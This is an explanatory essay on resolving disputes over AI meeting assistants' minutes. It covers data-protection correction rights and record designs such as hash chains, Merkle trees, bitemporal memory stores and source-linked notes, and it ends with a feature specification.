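Suppose an AI assistant's minutes of an October meeting include the line "The lawyer said she was happy with the contract." In January the supplier doubles its prices. The lawyer asks the company to correct the minutes because she remembers saying she would be happy with the contract if it had an exit clause. A colleague from finance objects. He remembers her approving the contract, and he cancelled the old supplier because of the line in the minutes. He thinks she is changing her account now that the deal has gone wrong.

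The company should first make sure that no evidence expires during the dispute. With the default setting, a transcript from mid-October would expire in mid-February. Under the GDPR, the lawyer can also ask the company to restrict its use of the line while it checks the line's accuracy.

Next, the company has to be clear that the line is about what she said, not whether the contract was any good. If she did say she was happy and has since changed her mind, the minutes are accurate and she has no right to change them.

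If there is a recording, someone other than the manager should play it to both of them, because the manager pushed for the deal and, as organiser, may be able to delete the file. If the recording includes the lawyer's "if", the company has to correct the minutes, and the colleague can't veto that. But he has a legitimate interest in the original wording, because it explains why he cancelled the old supplier. A dated correction beside the original line would respect both their claims. If the company expected a lawsuit, or were a public body, its duty to preserve evidence would usually rule out overwriting the line anyway.

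The case is much harder to resolve if the company used a recap that saved no transcript. Both people have read the minutes, so the colleague may be remembering the line in the minutes rather than the meeting, and hindsight may have shaped the lawyer's memory. Anything written before either of them saw the minutes is better evidence. An email the lawyer sent that afternoon asking the supplier for an exit clause would nearly settle the case.

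The more is at stake, the more carefully the company should investigate. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, takes the same approach in its guidance on AI training data, which advises organisations to put more effort into checking personal data when its accuracy matters more. If a director is considering disciplinary action against the lawyer, for example, the company should do more than have a quick word with the manager.

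If the evidence still doesn't settle the matter, the company should mark the line as disputed and attach both accounts. Choosing one version would present a guess as a fact, and deleting the line would remove the colleague's written reason for what he did. The GDPR already allows people to complete incomplete data with a statement of their own.

When the company corrects the data, the GDPR generally requires it to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An administrator can delete "Lawyer approved the contract" from the manager's Copilot memory. But if the manager also pasted the minutes into her own ChatGPT account, the company can only ask her to remove them, and until she does, ChatGPT may keep telling her that the lawyer approved.

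## Designs for records that can be checked

In the dispute over the October minutes, the company had to rely on whatever evidence survived. With a better-designed record, it could have found out whether anyone had changed the minutes, what the minutes contained on an earlier date, and whether the recording supported them. These checks need separate designs, because a record can pass one and fail another.

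### Detecting a change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. If the function is secure, changing one letter in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Someone who wrote down the hash of a meeting's minutes in September can calculate it again in January, and if the two hashes match, the minutes have not changed.

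Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, used hashes to prove when a document existed. The owner sends a time-stamping service only the hash, so the document stays private. The service adds the date and time and signs the result with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the service can produce. Each certificate also includes data from the one before it. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert a certificate into a sequence that other customers already hold. It could still invent a chain of certificates, but the chain would have to be longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

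A log can link its entries in the same way, which makes it a hash chain. The nth value in the chain is Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ), where Xₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Changing any entry changes its value and every later value. But checking an old entry against the latest value requires data for every entry in between.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each entry, then each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash is left, the root. Suppose a log contains the transcript of the September meeting, the notes of that meeting, a memory entry about the launch, and the notes of the October meeting. The second entry reads, "The manager suggested March if legal clears it." In December somebody changes it to "The team agreed to launch in March."

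| Level | Calculation | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ are the hashes of entries 1 to 4 | h₂ changes |
| Pairs | a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄) | a changes, b doesn't |
| Root | r = H(a ‖ b) | r changes |

Anyone who has the old root can now tell that something in the log is different.

The tree also allows a short proof that a single entry belongs to the log. To prove this for the second entry, the log's operator supplies the entry, h₁ and b. The person checking it calculates h₂, combines it with h₁ to get a, and combines a with b to get r, without seeing the other three entries. A proof for a log of four entries requires two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries requires at most 20.

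*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two designs on a log of 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took about three kilobytes with the paper's tree. The tree can also be used to prove that a later version of the log differs from an earlier one only by entries added at the end.

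### Why someone else must hold the root

Whoever runs the log can edit an entry, recalculate the hashes above it and present the new root as the original. The altered hash tree would be internally consistent. According to transparency.dev's guide *Verifiable data structures*, only comparing the new root with one someone saved earlier would expose the change.

A meeting assistant could email the root to all six attendees when the meeting ends. The manager could delete her copy but not the lawyer's. An administrator who controls everyone's mailbox might be able to replace all six, so at least one copy should go to somebody outside the company.

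A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and give different people different roots. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has this weakness. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling warn of it in *RFC 9162*, the system's version 2.0 specification, and say that people must therefore treat a log's operator as a trusted third party until other safeguards exist. Crosby and Wallach have the people who hold roots compare them, and assume that at least one of those people is honest. They also point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a root can tamper freely, so the lawyer's copy protects her only if somebody eventually checks the log against it.

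Haber and Stornetta proposed a way to date documents without a central service. The document's hash selects a set of users at random, and each of them signs it with the date. Someone who wanted a false date would have to keep altering the document until its hash selected only dishonest users. If a tenth of users were dishonest and ten had to sign, that would take about ten billion attempts on average.

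Merkle trees are a mature technology. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt would close its older public logs in February 2026 and keep only those with a newer design. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log of an agent's actions with encrypted contents. The log is anchored to a blockchain so that outsiders don't have to trust the operator. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that keeps a Merkle tree of hashes of an agent's memory entries.

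Recordings need a time stamp as early as possible, because a stamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time. Audio stamped on Friday could have been edited on Thursday. Haber and Stornetta proposed making stamping part of the event. In their example, a telephone exchange takes linking data from the previous call before it connects the next one, and passes on new data when that call ends. A notetaker could hash and sign audio while it records. Nobody could then generate a fake recording in January and pass it off as September's, although someone could still play a fake voice into the microphone undetected.

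### What the record said on an earlier date

A hash can show that a line changed but not what the earlier text was, so the software also has to keep old versions with their dates. Database designers distinguish valid time, the period during which a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, the period during which the database contained it. Jensen and Snodgrass (1999) write in *Temporal Data Management* that applications that need accountability rely on transaction time.

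Suppose that on 20 November the lawyer clears a May launch, but the assistant doesn't get the news until 2 December. On 20 January, a colleague plays the September recording and discovers that nobody had agreed on March. A database with both kinds of date would end up with four rows.

| Statement | Held from | Held until | Added to the record | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team plans to launch in March | 15 September | Open | 15 September | 2 December |
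| The team plans to launch in March | 15 September | 20 November | 2 December | 20 January |
| The team plans to launch in May | 20 November | Open | 2 December | Still current |
| The manager has suggested March if legal clears it, and no date is set | 15 September | 20 November | 20 January | Still current |

The December update records a change in the world, while the January update corrects a mistake in the record. *TGMS* (2026), a database design for AI agents, has a separate command for each kind of update, and both commands keep the earlier version. With the rows above, someone can look up what the record said on any date about any other date.

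| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Looking back from 25 January, what was the plan on 25 November? | May |
| What did the record give as the plan on 25 November itself? | March |
| On 10 January, what did the record say about October? | The team planned to launch in March |
| On 25 January, what did the record say about October? | The manager had suggested March, and no date was set |

If an employee booked advertising for March on 25 November, the second answer explains why. The plan had already changed, but anyone who consulted the assistant that day would have found the old one. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes another such database, calls this reconstructing "a past answer rather than a past world". The database shows only what information the assistant had, though. A model can misread a correct entry, so the company would also have to save the assistant's reply.

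Several memory systems for AI agents already work in a similar way. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial service that gives each fact four timestamps, matching the four date columns in the table of statements. It uses the date of a message to interpret phrases such as "two weeks ago". When a language model finds that a new fact contradicts an old one, the service marks the old one as no longer valid but keeps it. It always favours the newer information, so a mistaken remark in December could displace a correct one from November, though both would remain on file. The service can keep a history only of facts it has stored, and Zep missed about half of the updates in the test by Chen and colleagues.

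When two entries contradict each other, *TOKI* (2026) moves the rejected one to an audit record, from which people can recover it. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a system that keeps the original messages and links each new fact to the one it replaced. These designs take extra storage and effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping both kinds of date if an agent runs for weeks or months, if regulators require audits, or if decisions depend on past circumstances, such as the policy in force when someone signed a contract.

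Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, tested how much it helps to keep old versions of facts. They simulated software projects in which facts changed, such as which database a service used, and asked 93 questions about earlier dates. Mem0, which overwrites old facts, answered 27 correctly. Their system, LEDGER, keeps old facts but marks them as closed, and it answered 69 correctly. A model given the entire history answered 74 correctly.

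Across all 512 questions, however, LEDGER scored 91% and the model given the full history scored 82%, partly because that model sometimes relied on an outdated document instead of what the user had said. On new projects that the researchers had not used during development, the scores were closer, at 88% and 83%. The researchers designed both the system and the test, which favours their approach. In a separate test on long everyday chats, the structured record worked better when the original text was also available. LEDGER scored only 41% alone, but 75% when it could also search the original messages. This matched the score with the full history while reading about 1% as much text.

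LEDGER uses a single date for both purposes and treats a fact as true from the date somebody reported it. In the launch example, it would date the May plan from 2 December and give the wrong plan for 25 November.

Storing both dates also doesn't guarantee that a search will find the right version. Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, compared two searches on eight questions about time. The ordinary search found the answer to five and the date-aware search to three. The date-aware search first collected 100 similar passages from all versions and then discarded those with the wrong dates, so old versions crowded out some of the right answers. Eight questions are too few to prove much, but this explanation is plausible, and the researchers suggest a fix. Their system also stores only what the user wrote, so an investigator couldn't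 use it to find out what the assistant told anyone.

### Linking each sentence to its source

To judge whether "agreed" was a fair description of the meeting, a reader needs the part of the transcript it summarizes, because hashes and dates can't show this. Notetaking software can link each line of its notes to the transcript and to the matching moment in the audio, and mark any line that goes beyond what people said. If someone later disputes a line, the software can add their correction with their name and the date.

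| Line in the notes | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The manager said the team could aim for March if legal clears it | 20:14 to 20:19 | Stated |
| The team accepted March as a target | 20:14 to 20:40 | Inferred, because nobody objected |
| The lawyer will review the launch plan | 31:05 to 31:12 | Stated. Lawyer's correction, 16 September: "I said I would try to" |

The second line may be a reasonable guess, but the label warns readers not to treat it as a decision. LEDGER applies a stricter rule. It ranks sources by trust level and holds the assistant's own statements as unconfirmed until a more trusted source, such as the user, states the same thing. If the notes counted as the assistant's own statement, "Launch date: March" would have stayed unconfirmed. Such labels also have to survive later rewriting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes research in which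 agents misattributed facts and invented authority for them after plain-text memory lost its sources.

Even when a link leads to the right message, that message may not support the sentence. LEDGER discards a claim if the stored value doesn't appear in the message the claim cites. This removes invented values, but Islam and colleagues acknowledge that it lets through a value from a negated sentence or a sentence about something else. "March" would pass, because the manager did say it. A language model could judge whether the passage supports the whole sentence, but it would also make mistakes. Rasmussen and colleagues did not examine Zep's source links in their experiments, so their results don't show how often a link leads to the right message.

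Zep links facts to messages and messages to facts. The same arrangement could help with omissions, which ordinary links can't reveal. Software could list every passage of the transcript that the notes don't cite. For the October meeting, the list would include the engineer's and the lawyer's objections, along with a good deal of small talk. Somebody would still have to read the list, but it would be shorter than the transcript.

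It is less clear whether people would use the links. One view in the prototype by Asthana and colleagues divided a meeting into topics, with short summaries under each topic and the transcript under those. Seven Microsoft employees tried the prototype on their own meetings. They preferred this view for understanding a discussion and a list of highlights for a quick overview. They also wanted to use the recap as a shared document for reaching consensus. But a seven-person trial of a prototype can't show how often busy staff would open a transcript in their everyday work.

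Checking during the meeting is hard too. He, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that trying to read a running transcript while talking quickly overwhelmed them, so the system they describe in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* shows short summaries instead. If a participant notices that a summary credits the wrong person, they can say so aloud. The software then corrects the transcript and uses the passage to recognise the right speaker's voice in future.

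In a test on recorded meetings, this reduced speaker errors by 53%. However, a language model played the participants and could consult the correct transcript, whereas real people would have to rely on memory. He and his colleagues also warn that a mistaken summary can lead someone to "correct" a transcript that was right. Software should therefore keep the original wording beside every correction. Deletions need similar care, because people in Asthana's study deleted lines for various reasons, and a deleted line isn't necessarily false.

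Dividing the checking among colleagues would help. If each of the six colleagues opens a random 10% of the links and always recognises an error, the chance that at least one of them catches a particular false line is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the assistant instead asked each person to confirm the lines that name them, somebody would check every one of those lines, provided that people replied. A line that names nobody, such as "The team agreed to launch in March", would have to go to all six.

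A request to approve the notes should show the words from the transcript before the line from the notes, because reading a wrong account first can change what people remember. If someone doesn't reply, the software should record that they didn't reply, not that they approved.

### False, missing and confidential entries

A log that preserves every entry unaltered will also preserve a false summary. If the sentence "The team agreed to launch in March" was in the notes on 15 September, the hashes will prove that it hasn't changed since, and a careless reader may take this as proof that the team agreed. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could insert garbage into their log, and guarantee only that nobody can hide or alter it later without detection. Certificate Transparency similarly lets the people affected by a bad certificate find out about it, but doesn't stop anyone from issuing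 one.

A log also cannot protect information that was never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. At the September meeting, the lawyer's shrug and her private message would be missing from even the best log. An assistant could at least log when recording started, paused and stopped. A reader would then know about a ten-minute gap, though not what people said during it.

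The hardest conflict is between keeping evidence and respecting people's right to have data erased. In Niksarli and Baheti's system, the delete command marks a memory as ended but does not erase it. Their example of a useful history is a user who took no medication in January and mentioned a prescription in March, the sort of fact someone might want erased completely. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti, the open-source software underneath Zep, and found that it had no command to purge facts matching a query.

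When a user asks LEDGER to forget something, by contrast, it erases every past and present version and leaves a marker that something was deleted. In the tests where users only described what they wanted forgotten, none of the deleted values reached the answering model, while with Mem0, as the researchers had set it up, deleted values reached the model in 18 questions. The drawback is that an investigator can no longer find out what LEDGER used to contain. Deletion also doesn't reach earlier backups or system logs, which the operator has to clear separately.

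A partial solution is to put only hashes in the permanent log and keep the content elsewhere. If the company deletes the notes of the September meeting but keeps h₂, it can still calculate a and the root, so the other three entries remain checkable. The log then shows that a second entry existed, but not what it said. If the lawyer has kept a copy, the hash can confirm in a dispute that it is genuine.

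Short entries need extra protection. Anyone who suspects that a deleted entry read "Launch date:" followed by a month can hash all 12 possibilities and see which one matches. Mixing a long random value into each hash, and deleting that value along with the content, prevents this. *MemMark* (2026) includes such a value in its hashes of an agent's memory decisions. A system can also encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key on request, which makes encrypted copies in forgotten backups unreadable too. Neither method helps if somebody has already copied the plain text. The log may still reveal who met and when, and a hash that someone can connect to a person may count as personal data.

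A company could also hide the removal of an awkward transcript among its routine deletions. Crosby and Wallach's tree can guard against this. An entry can have a label, such as "important", and every hash above the entry depends on that label. The company can then delete unlabelled entries and prove that it deleted no labelled ones. A transcript under dispute could have a label that exempts it from the usual expiry date.

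Permanent records may also make people less frank, and colleagues may move the real discussion elsewhere, leaving the official record less complete. One compromise is to keep the recording until people have confirmed the notes and a set period for disputes has passed, then delete it and keep the notes and hashes. Anyone who found a mistake later would have no original to check, so the period should depend on how long the meeting's decisions could still cause trouble.

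### A minimal specification

A meeting assistant that follows these designs would need seven features. Parts of most of them exist, but in different products and prototypes.

| What the assistant should do | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|
| Keep the recording and transcript until the period for disputes ends | Microsoft Teams, where administrators choose how long to keep them |
| Hash the recording, transcript and notes when the meeting ends, and send the root to every attendee and one outsider | Certificate Transparency, and research prototypes for AI agents |
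| Link every line of the notes to its source, and mark inferences | Claude's chat search, which links answers to the original chats but doesn't write minutes |
| Ask people to confirm lines about them, and record silence as silence | The prototype by He and colleagues, which lets people correct speakers' names |
| Add dated corrections without erasing the original, and store both when a fact held and when the assistant recorded it | Zep, and in part Gemini, which keeps a history of changes to its memory summary |
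| Save later answers together with the entries behind them | ChatGPT, which keeps chats and can list some of the sources for a reply |
| On a valid request, delete the content and its key or random value, and leave a dated marker | LEDGER, which erases stored values and leaves a marker |

The links and the requests for confirmation should come first, because the evidence on AI summaries suggests that far more notes are wrong from the start than are tampered with later. In the September example, nobody altered the notes, so checking the hashes would not have caught the error. If all six colleagues had received the line "The team agreed to launch in March" that afternoon, with the manager's actual sentence above it, any of them could have restored the missing condition.
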